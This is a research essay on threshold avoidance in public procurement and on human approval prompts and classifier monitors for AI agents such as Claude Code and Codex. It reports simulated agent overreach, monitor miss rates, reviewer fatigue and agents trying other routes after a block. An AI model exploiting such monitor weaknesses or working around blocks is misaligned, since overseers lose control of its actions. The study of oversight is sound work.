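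Colombian buyers in this system have to hold an auction for every purchase, and the type depends on the purchase's estimated value. Below a lower threshold, any firm can bid and the lowest price wins. Between the lower and upper thresholds, the buyer scores bids on quality as well as price and can limit the number of bidders to ten. Above the upper threshold, the buyer has to hold a full public auction. The three procedures take about two, four and nine weeks, respectively.

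In 2019 the lower threshold was $7,112 for offices with annual budgets under $30.84 million and $11,430 for offices in the next category. An office just over the budget cutoff could therefore use the simplest auction for purchases both below and just above $7,112, while a similar office just under the cutoff could use it only below $7,112. Ivars and Olave Cruz use the slightly larger offices' contracts as the counterfactual and pool these comparisons across budget categories.

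A buyer whose purchase should cost $7,250 can avoid the threshold by lowering the estimate to $6,900 (shifting) or holding two auctions of $4,000 each (splitting). Shifting, splitting and giving up the purchase each affect the counts of contracts differently.

| Response | Contracts below the threshold | Contracts above the threshold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shifting | One more, close to the threshold | One fewer, close to the threshold | Unchanged |
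| Splitting | Two or more extra, possibly far below | One fewer, possibly far above | Rises |
| Abandonment | Unchanged | One fewer | Falls |

At the lower threshold, Ivars and Olave Cruz found 931 extra contracts just below the line and 889 missing just above it, which is the pattern shifting would produce. The right mixture of splitting and abandonment could give the same totals, so they also searched for split contracts directly. Their algorithm flags contracts from one buyer that are of the same type, fall within seven days of each other, and have similar values and durations. They attributed only 124 of the 931 extra contracts to splitting. An official could evade the algorithm by waiting two weeks or making the pieces unequal, but shifting still appears to account for most of the extra contracts.

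The evidence at the upper threshold is much less clear. Ivars and Olave Cruz conclude that splitting seems to be the main response there. Splitting should raise the number of contracts, but they found only 87 extra contracts below the line and 154 missing above it, and their algorithm detected almost no splitting. The counts fit abandonment better, which they also suggest. Splitting remains possible if the pieces were too small to fall within the range counted.

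Their reason for expecting more splitting at high thresholds comes from a model of the buyer's choice. Shifting means buying less, whereas splitting preserves the purchase but requires another auction. In the model, splitting is better for the buyer when

k × (n − 1)/(n + 1) > τ

where k is the threshold, n is the number of bidders and τ is the buyer's cost of running one simple auction. The fraction is the share of the purchase's value that the buyer expects to keep after paying the winner. With four bidders it is 60%, so if an auction takes $3,000 of staff time, splitting is worthwhile only when the threshold is above $5,000.

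Officials seem to have avoided the rules partly to save time. At the lower threshold, bunching was almost twice as large in the last quarter of the year as in the second or third, when there was less pressure to spend the remaining budget. At the upper threshold, where the procedures take longer, bunching peaked in the third quarter.

Ivars and Olave Cruz report that manipulation at the lower threshold did little harm. They found no consistent effect on the number of bidders, repeat winners, duration or the gap between the estimated and final price. But these estimates are imprecise. In the simplest version of the estimate, the effect could be anything from half a bidder fewer to one and a half more, and the average auction of the simplest type has only 3.5 bidders.

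Some buyers may also lower their estimates to get below a threshold without buying less. The final value exceeded the estimate in 13% of contracts from the simplest auction and 30% of those from the middle one.

### Hidden owners and connected firms

In the Czech Republic and Hungary, officials who kept a contract below a threshold could choose which firms competed for it. A Czech reform in July 2006 let officials invite at least five firms of their choice if the contract's estimated value was below a new threshold. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, found that contracts then bunched just below the thresholds, more so for construction and services than for goods.

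They also found that manipulated contracts were three times as likely to go to anonymous firms. Czech companies could then issue shares that belonged to whoever held the certificate, with no record of the owner, so an official could secretly own part of the winning firm. Wanting to save time wouldn't explain a preference for such firms. However, anonymous firms won only a small share of all contracts, so most manipulated contracts probably still went to firms with traceable owners.

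Hungary introduced a similar rule in 2011. For non-construction contracts with an estimated value below 25 million forints (about $90,000), buyers could invite as few as three firms instead of holding an open auction. *Discretion and Corruption in Public Procurement* (Szucs, 2017) found a large new spike in contracts just below this threshold.

Szucs also shows that this kind of bunching can badly mislead an RD study. A simple comparison at the threshold suggests that winning firms were about 32% less productive just below it than just above. After correcting for how buyers sorted around the threshold, Szucs estimates that discretion lowered productivity by 12%. The same manipulation hardly affected the result for prices, which were 9% higher in the simple comparison and 8% higher after correction. A density test would have given the same result for both outcomes, even though the bias was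 much larger for productivity.

The correction uses open auctions held before and after the reform. After the reform, buyers who wanted discretion could leave open auctions for contracts below the threshold, but few did so for contracts far above it, because they would have had to cut the contract's value too much. Comparing how the remaining open auctions changed at different distances from the threshold therefore shows what kind of buyer left. Those buyers tended to pick less productive firms even in open auctions.

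Political connections help explain why buyers wanted discretion. When a politically connected firm took part, buyers were willing to give up an additional 25 percentage points of contract value to get discretion. The published version, *Discretion and Favoritism in Public Procurement* (Szucs 2024), again finds that discretion raised prices, led to less productive contractors and benefited firms connected to the governing party.

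Newer Czech evidence is more mixed. *Discretion and political favoritism* (Celis Galvez, Titl and Schotanus, 2025) studied construction contracts around reforms in 2012 and 2016. Contracts bunched below the thresholds before and after the reforms. Final prices fell when a reform reduced discretion, except in contracts that went to politically connected firms. If discretion alone made contracts expensive, prices should also have risen when a reform increased it, but they didn't.

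### Avoidance that improved results

In the US data, contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 did better once the simplified procedure covered them. Carril compared them with smaller contracts that the change didn't affect and estimated that cost overruns fell by about $2,800 per contract (32%), delays by 5.7 days (7%), and the number of modifications by 7.5%. On an index that combines these measures with two others, the improvement was only about 0.03 standard deviations.

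These measures describe how smoothly a contract ran, which may differ from whether the government got something good. Carril compared the index with senior officials' ratings of federal IT projects, and contracts for better-rated projects scored higher. The group after 2011 also includes purchases that officers would previously have abandoned. Carril argues that these were probably worse than average, so the true benefit may be larger. But they may also have been simple purchases that weren't worth weeks of paperwork and had less to go wrong. The results barely changed when Carril compared purchases of the same product by the same office, which makes a large bias less likely.

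The evidence from Italy is stronger. *Procurement with Manipulation* (Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2022) covers 35,100 public works from 2000 to 2005. Officials could more easily restrict an auction to firms they had invited below thresholds of €200,000 and €300,000. An engineer employed by the purchasing body estimated each project's value. There were about 400 extra contracts just below €200,000 and 253 just below €300,000.

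Most of the bunching came from bodies whose leaders the central government appoints, such as ministries and the road authority. Municipalities and provinces, which have elected leaders, followed the same law and showed no significant bunching. Coviello and colleagues suggest that elected leaders avoid bunching because they fear a scandal. The two groups differ in many other ways, including the education of their managers, but appointed leadership was also one of the main predictors of bunching in a statistical search through more than 100 variables.

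To estimate the effect of the manipulation, Coviello and colleagues took the whole range of values that contracts moved from or to, and compared the average outcome in that range with the average predicted from contracts outside it. Moving a contract within the range changes the average only if it also changes the contract's outcome. This avoids the sorting problem that distorts RD, although abandoned projects could still bias the estimates. The table gives the estimated effects for appointed bodies.

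| Outcome | €200,000 threshold | €300,000 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bidders | −5% | −24% |
| Winning discount from the estimated value | +4% | −11% |
| Total duration of the works | −11% | −14% |
| Cost overruns | −17% | −35% |
| Share of repeat winners | +23% | +47% |

Delays also fell, by about 11 days at the lower threshold and 25 at the higher one. Officials seem to have used their discretion to rehire firms that had done well, since repeat awards were more common after good performance.

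A reform in July 2006 lowered the €300,000 threshold to €100,000, which allowed a further test. For appointed bodies, the bunching at €300,000 disappeared. Coviello and colleagues compared the change in the affected range with the change in other contracts and in elected bodies. They estimate that works took 29% longer and delays rose by 92%. Cost overruns also appeared to rise, but the estimate was imprecise and not statistically significant. If the earlier improvement had come only from which contracts officials chose to manipulate, the stricter rule would not be expected to make results worse.

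### Why the findings disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured.

| Study | Who won | Price | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palguta and Pertold, Czech Republic | More firms with hidden owners | – | Not measured |
| Szucs, Hungary | Less productive firms | 8% higher | Not measured |
| Carril, United States | – | – | Fewer overruns and delays |
| Coviello and colleagues, Italy | More repeat winners | Mixed | Fewer overruns and delays |

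The two critical studies look mainly at who won and at what price, while the two favorable ones rely on how the work went. A study of Italy that covered only the award of contracts would have found fewer bidders, the same firms winning again and, at the higher threshold, smaller discounts, a pattern much like favoritism. Conversely, some of the Hungarian contracts may have gone well despite their higher prices.

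The price measures also have a weakness, because both Szucs and Coviello et al. compare the winning bid with the buyer's own estimate. If an official lowers the estimate without buying less, the price looks worse even if the government pays the same amount.

The remaining disagreement probably reflects officials' motives. In *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, an earlier draft of the Czech study, Palguta and Pertold (2015) distinguish three motives that produce the same bunching. An official may want to save the organization time and money, which may improve results; to save personal effort, which may lead to a careless choice of supplier; or to help an allied firm, which defeats the purpose of the rule. Coviello and colleagues attribute the difference between countries to institutions, since Italy monitors purchasing more than most countries with similar levels of development.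 Their results don't prove that Italian officials were honest. As they explain in a VoxEU column, the same improvement could occur with bribery if the firm that pays the bribe also does better work.

Carril estimates that officials who shared the government's goals handled 82% of US contracts. Using this estimate as evidence that motives explain the good American results is partly circular. Carril assumes that such officials do better with discretion and the others do worse, and then infers the share of each from the quality of contracts below the threshold. Anything else that improved those contracts would also raise the estimated share of officials with good motives.

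Carril estimates that the full US procedure costs the officer and the firm an average of $12,800 per contract, so it has to prevent at least that much waste to be worthwhile. An 8% price increase on a $90,000 Hungarian contract is $7,200, so if a Hungarian auction cost as much to run as the American procedure, avoiding it could save money even though prices rose. But the Hungarian procedure may well be cheaper, and this comparison ignores the loss of productivity. The best US threshold in Carril's model is $345,000, far above the actual one, while the best Hungarian threshold in the model from Szucs's 2017 paper is around 6 million forints, or a quarter of the actual one.

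### From officials to agent users

These results suggest that people will avoid an agent's approval threshold when getting approval is burdensome enough. A confirmation prompt that takes five seconds should cause far less bunching than a procedure that takes weeks. An employee who has to wait two days for a manager's approval is closer to the officials' position, and is probably most tempted to stay below the threshold when a deadline or the end of a budget year is near.

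The officials could stay under the threshold more easily, however, because they or their colleagues estimated the value of each contract. Many agent purchases have posted prices, so a user can't record $104 headphones as a $99 purchase and has to choose a cheaper pair or remove something else from the order. The Czech results support this distinction, since goods showed less bunching than construction or services, and Palguta and Pertold suggest that goods are easier to specify and check. Staying under a threshold should be easier when a user gives an agent a budget for open-ended work, such as renting computing power, because the user can set a low budget and add to it later, as some Colombian buyers may have done.

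Splitting may be more common among AI agents buying for consumers than among US officials, who break federal rules if they split a contract. A consumer who divides an order usually breaks no rule. In Ivars and Olave Cruz's model, splitting becomes attractive at lower thresholds as the cost of each additional purchase falls. For an agent that can place two orders as easily as one, the main cost of splitting may be a second delivery charge.

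Users may also abandon purchases or make them without the agent, and the agent's records might not show the difference. A company could check by comparing those records with employees' card statements. If the company raised its threshold, it could apply Carril's method to both to estimate how many purchases were really new.

Whether avoiding approval does harm probably depends on whose money is at stake. A user who avoids an approval prompt on a personal purchase bears the loss if the agent has chosen badly, and so has little reason to favor a bad seller. Public officials spend other people's money, as do employees who use a company's agent, so a manager's approval may guard against self-dealing as well as the agent's mistakes.

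If risk compensation occurs, it should affect the purchases that go through the stricter check, because people believe someone has examined those. Carril found more overruns and delays in contracts above the threshold. This is equally consistent with officers relaxing after a demanding procedure and with Carril's own explanation, that the procedure kept officers from using their judgment. Distinguishing the two would require records of how closely officers supervised each contract after signing it, which none of these studies had.

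## Experiments on people who approve agents' actions

A confirmation prompt protects the user only if they read it. Several experiments have tested how often people refuse an agent's bad requests. These experiments measure how a prompt affects the action that triggered it, which is the most direct of a safeguard's three effects and the easiest to test without a threshold.

### A dangerous command among routine prompts

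When Anthropic announced that an automatic classifier would replace most of Claude Code's permission prompts by default, it published an experiment comparing the classifier with the prompts. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but didn't know on what.

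Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command, while the classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). The classifier would still have let 11% through, as the software developer Simon Willison notes. Human review would have added little protection against those, since testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it caught. Using both checks would have stopped 89.6% of the commands.

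Anthropic was testing its own product, and the result supports a decision it was announcing. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less reason than real users to worry about lost files, but people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Even so, real users would have to be several times as careful as these testers to match the classifier.

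Refusals fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but so could differences between testers, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say that the vendor chose the command's position at random. Only testers who got through 50 prompts could see a dangerous command that late, and they may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

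### Rules that users write in advance

Users might make better decisions if they set rules before the agent starts work. Ting Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, with 113 US residents who didn't work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed for the tasks they had assigned, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, meaning they went beyond the request, for example by buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

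The first group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model allowed eight actions automatically and referred the other ten, including all the overreaching ones, to the user. People in the third group set four rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | User-written rules |
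|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 60% | 54% | 40% |
| Overreach prompts approved | 40% | 46% | 67% |

After adjustment, user-written rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approval of each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Participants set 114 of the 140 rules to "ask", so the rules allowed or blocked very little without a prompt. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when prompted, and "allow" rules had let through the other 15.

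Participants who wrote rules therefore approved more overreach when asked. Yan cautions that the approval rates aren't fully comparable, since this group saw prompts only for actions that their "ask" rules covered. But this can't explain the whole gap, because even if they had refused all 46 overreaching actions that their rules settled automatically, they would have approved 133 of 245, or 54%, still a higher rate than in either other group. The comparison is also weaker because 19 of the 35 rule-writers joined after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them.

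The experiment can't show why the rule-writers approved more, because the three designs differed in several ways at once and participants reported a similar sense of control in all of them. One possible explanation is risk compensation, in which someone who has written a rule feels that they have already dealt with the danger and reviews the prompt less critically. Participants approved 24 of 56 actions of a kind that they had said beforehand the assistant should never take. But some of the approvals were reasonable. For example, calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach, and 88% of the people who were asked about every action allowed it.

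### What the prompt shows

People refused far more bad requests in Yan's experiment than in Anthropic's. The refusal rate was also higher than Anthropic's in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, where participants refused 45% of unsafe requests even with a conventional prompt. One likely reason is that bad requests were common in these two experiments, making up half of all requests in one and 7 of 18 in the other, so participants had reason to look for them. Anthropic's testers saw only one bad request, sometimes after dozens of harmless prompts, which is closer to ordinary work.

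The content of the prompt also affects what people approve. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* used cases in which a request looks harmless on its own, such as sending a file to an approved auditor, but the agent built the file from data the user had said must stay private. Participants approved 55% of unsafe requests when the prompt gave only the usual short description, and 32.5% when it also included the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps. They approved 24.2% when the same facts were rearranged around a short statement of the consequence, though the difference between these two fuller prompts could be due to chance. Participants took longer to decide with the fuller prompts, with a median of 16 seconds for the short description and 33 for the consequence statement.

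An RD estimate therefore applies to one version of a prompt. If a vendor rewrites its prompt during the study period, the analyst should estimate the jump separately before and after the change.

### How often users should check

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the timing of confirmation as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents that asked for confirmation only at the end of a task. When the result was wrong, people usually reviewed the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked waiting until the end to check.

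Their model chooses the checkpoints that minimize the expected time for this process. It assumes that one mistake makes every later step wrong. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j. If each kind of cost is the same at every step, the expected time to finish the task is

T(i, j) = c + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [(m − i)d + f + (j − m + 1)r + V(m − 1)]

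where the sum runs over the steps from i + 1 to j. Here c is the time a check takes, d the time to inspect one step while looking for the mistake, f the time to explain the correction and r the time the agent needs to redo a step. V(k) is the shortest expected time to finish once the user has confirmed step k. The method calculates V for the last steps first and works backwards.

In Zhou and colleagues' shopping task, the agent took eight steps, each with an 87.5% chance of being right, so the chance of a perfect run was about 34%. Redoing a step took 20 seconds. If the first step was wrong and the user checked only at the end, the agent had to redo all eight steps, which took 160 seconds. A check after step four would have cut that to 80 seconds, but it would have saved no time if the mistake was in the last step.

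They then tested the model's schedule on 48 people, who supervised simulated agents doing shopping, image editing and a cooking video game. Each person completed seven trials, six of which contained an error. The model's schedule cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds with a single check at the end to 229 seconds, and 81% of participants preferred it. As expected, the benefit depended on where the error was. The schedule saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late.

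The benefit should shrink as agents improve. If each of the eight steps had a 99% chance of being right, 92% of runs would be perfect, and most intermediate checks would waste time. The model also assumes that users notice any mistake when they check. Users failed to identify the mistake in 5 of the preliminary study's 40 trials, and Anthropic's testers let most dangerous commands through. If people miss most mistakes, more checks may take time without catching much, and the extra prompts may make them miss more.

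### How earlier prompts change the next one

Evidence from outside the laboratory also suggests that people become less careful with repetition. Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes proposed by AI agents. When reviews were ranked by each reviewer's experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth to 42.4% in the latest, while the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient in general. However, the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it with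 fewer comments would have been sensible.

Seeing an agent fail may restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. In the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the agent sometimes produced code that visibly failed a test. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects in the very next task, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from six people and is suspiciously low. Participants had caught 39% of hidden defects before the visible failure, so if its effect had simply faded, the rate should have returned to about 39%, not fallen to 9%.

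For an RD study, this means that the effect of a prompt depends on how many prompts the user has already seen. The estimate at a cutoff c is an average over users with different histories:

τ(c) = Σ wₖ(c) × τₖ

where τₖ is the effect of a prompt on someone who has already seen k prompts, and wₖ(c) is the share of cases at the cutoff that involve such a person. Moving the threshold changes these shares. Suppose Anthropic's figures are the true refusal rates, 17% for users who have seen few prompts and 5% for users who have seen many. With a high threshold, 90% of the users who face a dangerous action near the line might have seen few prompts. RD would then find that a prompt stops 15.8% of those actions. If a lower threshold produced so many prompts that only 30% of these users had seen few, RD would find 8.6%, even if the actions near the new threshold were otherwise the same.

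A company that used the first estimate to predict the effect of lowering its threshold would expect almost twice the actual benefit from each new prompt. The extra prompts would also make the existing prompts for riskier actions less effective.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulates this feedback. An agent prompts a reviewer whenever an action's risk score reaches a threshold, and the chance that the reviewer judges the ℓ-th prompt correctly is

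r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the number of prompts the reviewer can handle before tiring. If C is 25, the reviewer is right every time up to the 25th prompt, 60% of the time on the 45th, and 20% of the time from the 65th onwards. Turan applied this to 125 coding actions, many of them deliberately difficult to judge. With the best threshold, the agent asked about 64% of actions and 42% of the dangerous ones went through. When it asked about every action, 57% went through.

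These results follow from the assumed formula, as Turan acknowledges, and the formula may overstate reviewers' accuracy in some ways and understate it in others. It assumes that a fresh reviewer makes no mistakes, whereas Anthropic's testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands early on. It also assumes that reviewers never recover, though real users take breaks. The simulation still shows why a good estimate at one threshold isn't enough to choose a better threshold.

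An analyst could estimate the jump separately for users who have seen few prompts and users who have seen many. Each estimate could be valid for its group, but comparing them wouldn't isolate the effect of fatigue, because people who have seen many prompts also use the agent more and give it different work. Randomly assigning thresholds to users would solve this, because some of the difference in how many prompts they had seen would then be due to chance.

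### After the user approves

A prompt that users almost always approve stops few actions directly, but it may change what users do next. Someone who approves the deletion of 40 files may open the folder afterwards to see what is left, or may consider the matter settled and not check. Zhou and colleagues' model similarly assumes that every step before a successful check is correct, and it never returns to those steps. If real users do the same after approving a prompt they barely read, the prompt will reduce later checking.

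The approval experiments don't show which response is more common, because none followed participants to see whether a prompt they had approved made them inspect later work more or less closely. Anthropic's vendor recorded whether testers approved the dangerous command, and the other experiments also stopped at the decision or asked for opinions afterwards. RD could estimate this effect from ordinary usage records, even if users approved every prompt, as long as the records showed what users opened, changed or undid afterwards.

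### Avoiding the prompt

None of these experiments varied the position of a threshold, so none can measure bunching. The researchers also fixed the requests in advance. Yan's participants could refuse the $25 lounge pass, but they couldn't ask for a $19 one or split the payment.

Participants in Yan's experiment could have removed all prompts for a category by choosing "allow", but they did so for only 10 of 140 rules. This weakly suggests that they didn't much mind prompts, at least during a session of about 11 minutes with nothing real at stake. People who use an agent all day may feel differently.

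Researchers could measure how people avoid approval prompts by giving participants a shopping list and a budget, letting them write the orders themselves, and randomly assigning each person an approval threshold of $20 or $40. If orders clustered just below $20 in one group and just below $40 in the other, the threshold would be the cause. Varying the time approval takes, from one click to several minutes, would show how inconvenient a prompt has to be before people change their orders to avoid it.

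## Classifier checks and denial limits in deployed coding agents

The approval experiments ended when people made their decision, but a deployed agent's records could also cover what people do afterwards. Anthropic has described Claude Code's auto mode in enough detail to consider whether an RD study could use such records. The data customers can export probably wouldn't be enough, because they appear to contain verdicts without scores. Anthropic may be better placed to run such a study, since its classifier computes a score internally.

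### The path of an action

Most actions in Claude Code's auto mode never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies the user's rules, which can allow a command, forbid it or require the user's approval. It then lets Claude read files and edit project files without a check, with a few exceptions. The classifier reviews the rest, such as shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

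Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that, as of March 2026, checked Claude's actions in two stages. A fast filter answered only yes or no on whether to block an action, with instructions to block when in doubt. If the answer was yes, the model reviewed the action again and reasoned in writing before deciding. Both stages received the user's messages and Claude's actions but not Claude's explanations, so Claude couldn't argue for an action. The table gives the error rates.

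| Test actions | Errors after the fast filter | Errors after both stages |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary actions from Anthropic staff | 8.5% blocked | 0.4% blocked |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 6.6% allowed | 17% allowed |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% allowed | 5.7% allowed |

The slower review removed nearly all the false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. The 17% miss rate is based on about nine missed actions, so the true rate could be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to.

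OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar check in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox that limits which files and networks it can reach. When an action needs to go outside the sandbox, a second agent approves or denies it and gives a reason. OpenAI reports that this agent approves around 99% of the actions it reviews, and that sessions stop for a person about 200 times less often than with manual approval.

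### Verdicts without scores

Even a yes-or-no filter has a number behind it. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so the filter might give "yes" 52% and "no" 48%. If it always chooses the likelier of the two, the probability of "yes" is a running variable with a cutoff of 50%. Models are often nearly certain, so most probabilities would probably lie close to 0 or 100%. An analyst could spread them out by using the log-odds,

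x = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

where p is the probability of "yes". The cutoff is then zero, and probabilities of 99% and 99.9% become 4.6 and 6.9.

Anthropic hasn't said whether it keeps this probability. According to Anthropic's *Configure auto mode*, by September 2026 the classifier scored each action on an internal severity scale in most sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the scale's range or cutoff. If the scale has only a few whole-number levels, it has the same weakness as OpenHands' low, medium and high ratings.

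Neither company appears to export a score. Anthropic lets companies that use Cowork, its agent for office work, collect records that give the classifier's verdict as allow, block, no usable verdict or unavailable. The records can also name the rule the action matched. For Codex, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the tool's name, the decision, and whether the user or the configuration made it. Codex also stores transcripts of its reviews, but the written reasons in them don't show how close the reviewer came to the opposite decision.

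Having another model score the stored actions afterwards wouldn't solve the problem. That score wasn't used to decide which actions to block, so the chance of a block would rise gradually with it instead of jumping at a cutoff.

### The effect of the second stage

If Anthropic kept the fast filter's probabilities, a regression discontinuity at the 50% cutoff would be fuzzy, because actions that cross it go to a slower review that usually allows them. Of the 10,000 ordinary actions, the filter flagged about 850, and the slower review blocked about 40 of those, or 4.7%. The share is probably lower near the cutoff, where flagged actions have the lowest probabilities. The review would block a larger share of dangerous actions, but these are much rarer.

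If the chance of a block jumps by only 4.7 percentage points at the threshold, a one-point error in the outcome would become a 21-point error in the estimated effect. The study would need about 450 times as many actions as a sharp design to be as precise.

A score from the slower review would work better in principle. It would give a sharp design, since among the actions that reach this stage, those above the cutoff are blocked and those below it run. However, the model reasons in writing before it answers. Once it has written a case for blocking, the probability of "yes" may be close to 100%, even if a second attempt would have ended in "no". The final probability would then be a poor guide to which actions the classifier nearly allowed.

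### Using random variation in the verdicts

Such variation between attempts may be useful, and there is weak evidence of it in Anthropic's results. An error rate of 6.6% on 52 actions is 3.4 errors, but a single run can only produce a whole number, so Anthropic probably averaged several runs in which the filter's verdicts differed.

Eckles, Ignatiadis, Wager and Wu (2020), in *Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, show how noise in the running variable can replace the continuity assumption. They treat the measured value as a true value plus random error. A patient's blood count, for instance, varies from one test to the next, so two patients with the same true count can fall on different sides of a treatment cutoff by chance. Researchers can't see the true counts, but if they know how the errors are distributed, they can weight the patients so that the treated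 and untreated groups have nearly the same mix of true counts. The errors must affect the outcome only through the treatment.

An analyst can measure a classifier's noise by running it again on the same input. If Anthropic stored everything the classifier read before a decision, it could rerun the classifier on that input 100 times and record how often it blocked the action. Analysts could then compare blocked and allowed actions that had the same chance of being blocked. This works even if the original record contains only a yes or a no.

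Suppose 1,000 actions each have a 20% chance of being blocked and another 1,000 each have an 80% chance. Without a block, users would check 20% of later work after actions in the first group and 40% after actions in the second, because the second group comes from more worrying sessions. A block raises the share of later work that users check by 5 percentage points in every case.

| Chance of a block | Later checking if allowed | Later checking if blocked | Difference |
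|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% (800 actions) | 25% (200 actions) | 5 points |
| 80% | 40% (200 actions) | 45% (800 actions) | 5 points |
| All actions together | 24% | 41% | 17 points |

The simple comparison gives 17 points because most blocked actions come from the more worrying sessions. Comparing actions with the same chance of being blocked gives the correct 5 points.

The replays would need the same model, rules and conversation as the original decision, and a vendor may have retired the model by then. The great majority of actions would probably get the same verdict every time and so contribute nothing. Even so, this may be the most promising approach for a vendor, because the randomness comes from the classifier and users can't influence it.

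### Rules that let actions skip the check

As of June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule by hand to allow certain shell commands without a prompt. It counted 5% who allow every shell command and another 43% who allow programs such as Python, which can run almost any code. Auto mode ignores these broad rules. Narrow rules, such as permission to run a project's tests, still apply, and actions that match them never receive a score.

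An approval rule that existed before the study doesn't bias the comparison at the cutoff, because the actions it covers are missing from both sides. But the result applies only to actions that users haven't approved in advance.

Rules that users add after a block are a bigger problem. If the classifier keeps blocking a company's routine upload, the user may allow the command. Later uploads then disappear from the data, while similar actions that scored just below the cutoff remain. After several blocks, Claude Code can even offer to draft a description of the user's trusted systems, which makes the classifier less likely to block actions involving them. An analyst could avoid most of this bias by using only actions from before a user's first block.

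Anthropic also offers a setting that suspends all shell allow rules during auto mode, so the classifier reviews every shell command. A company that turned it on for all its developers would have more complete data, but with some delay.

### Updates to the classifier

A score of 0.6 from one model may not mean the same as 0.6 from another. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March 2026. By November, according to Anthropic, the default was Claude Sonnet 5 and users could choose a different model.

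The rules also change between versions. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, versions of Claude Code before 2.1.203 blocked Claude from pushing code directly to a project's default branch, the main shared copy of the code. The next versions allowed routine pushes to it, and since version 2.1.211 Claude can push to almost any branch. The same command could therefore be blocked one month and allowed another.

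Analysts can deal with this by estimating the jump separately for each combination of model and product version, then averaging the estimates. In September, the classifier's model normally stayed the same within a session, which makes this easier.

A researcher could also study a rule change without using a score. Users install updates at different times, so the researcher could track how people's behavior changed after they received version 2.1.203 and compare them with people who hadn't yet updated. This would estimate the effect of removing one kind of block.

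### When a blocked agent tries another route

When Claude Code blocks an action, it tells Claude to look for a safer approach and not to work around the block. OpenAI reports that in its internal use, Codex finds an acceptable solution after more than half of denials. The check therefore partly determines which action an agent finally takes.

Suppose 100 first attempts score just above the cutoff and are blocked, and another 100 score just below it. In 60 of the blocked cases, the agent then finds another route that scores just below the cutoff. An analyst who used the final action would count 160 cases below the cutoff and 40 above it. Those 40 would mostly be tasks with no safe route, such as ones that require deleting a database, so they would differ from the other 160 even if blocks had no effect on users.

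The running variable therefore has to be the score of the first attempt. Claude Code's records make that attempt fairly easy to find, because all events that follow one user message share an identifier. An analyst could take the first reviewed action after each message. But if the message is "try again without touching the database", the user is already responding to an earlier block, so the first reviewed action of the session is a safer choice. Users can also clear some blocks by naming the exact action in their next message, which would change the score of a second attempt.

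Agents probably have little precise control over the first score. Claude isn't shown the classifier's severity rating for an action, and the classifier doesn't receive Claude's explanations. Codex's reviewer does receive the updates Codex has given the user, so Codex's wording could influence the verdict. OpenAI says it monitors for attempts to game the reviewer.

### Limits on the number of blocks

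Claude Code's limits of 3 blocks in a row and 20 in a session are poor cutoffs for regression discontinuity, because every session that reached 20 blocks was once at 19. Sessions that reach 20 are also likely to be longer.

Suppose the return of prompts has no effect, and all users open a changed file once every ten minutes. Sessions that end at 19 blocks last two hours on average, and those that reach 20 last three. Users in the second group open 18 files instead of 12 because their sessions are an hour longer, but the difference could be mistaken for extra care.

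Sessions that reach a limit are also unusual. If each harmless action had an independent 0.4% chance of being blocked, the chance that three given actions in a row would all be blocked is about 1 in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore almost always mean that the agent is attempting something dangerous or that the classifier is repeating a mistake. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually happen because the classifier lacks context about the user's systems.

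A better analysis would measure behavior over a fixed period after each block. Let r(k) be the rate at which users check files in the ten minutes after block number k, among sessions that reached that block. The effect of the limit is then estimated as

r(20) − predicted r(20)

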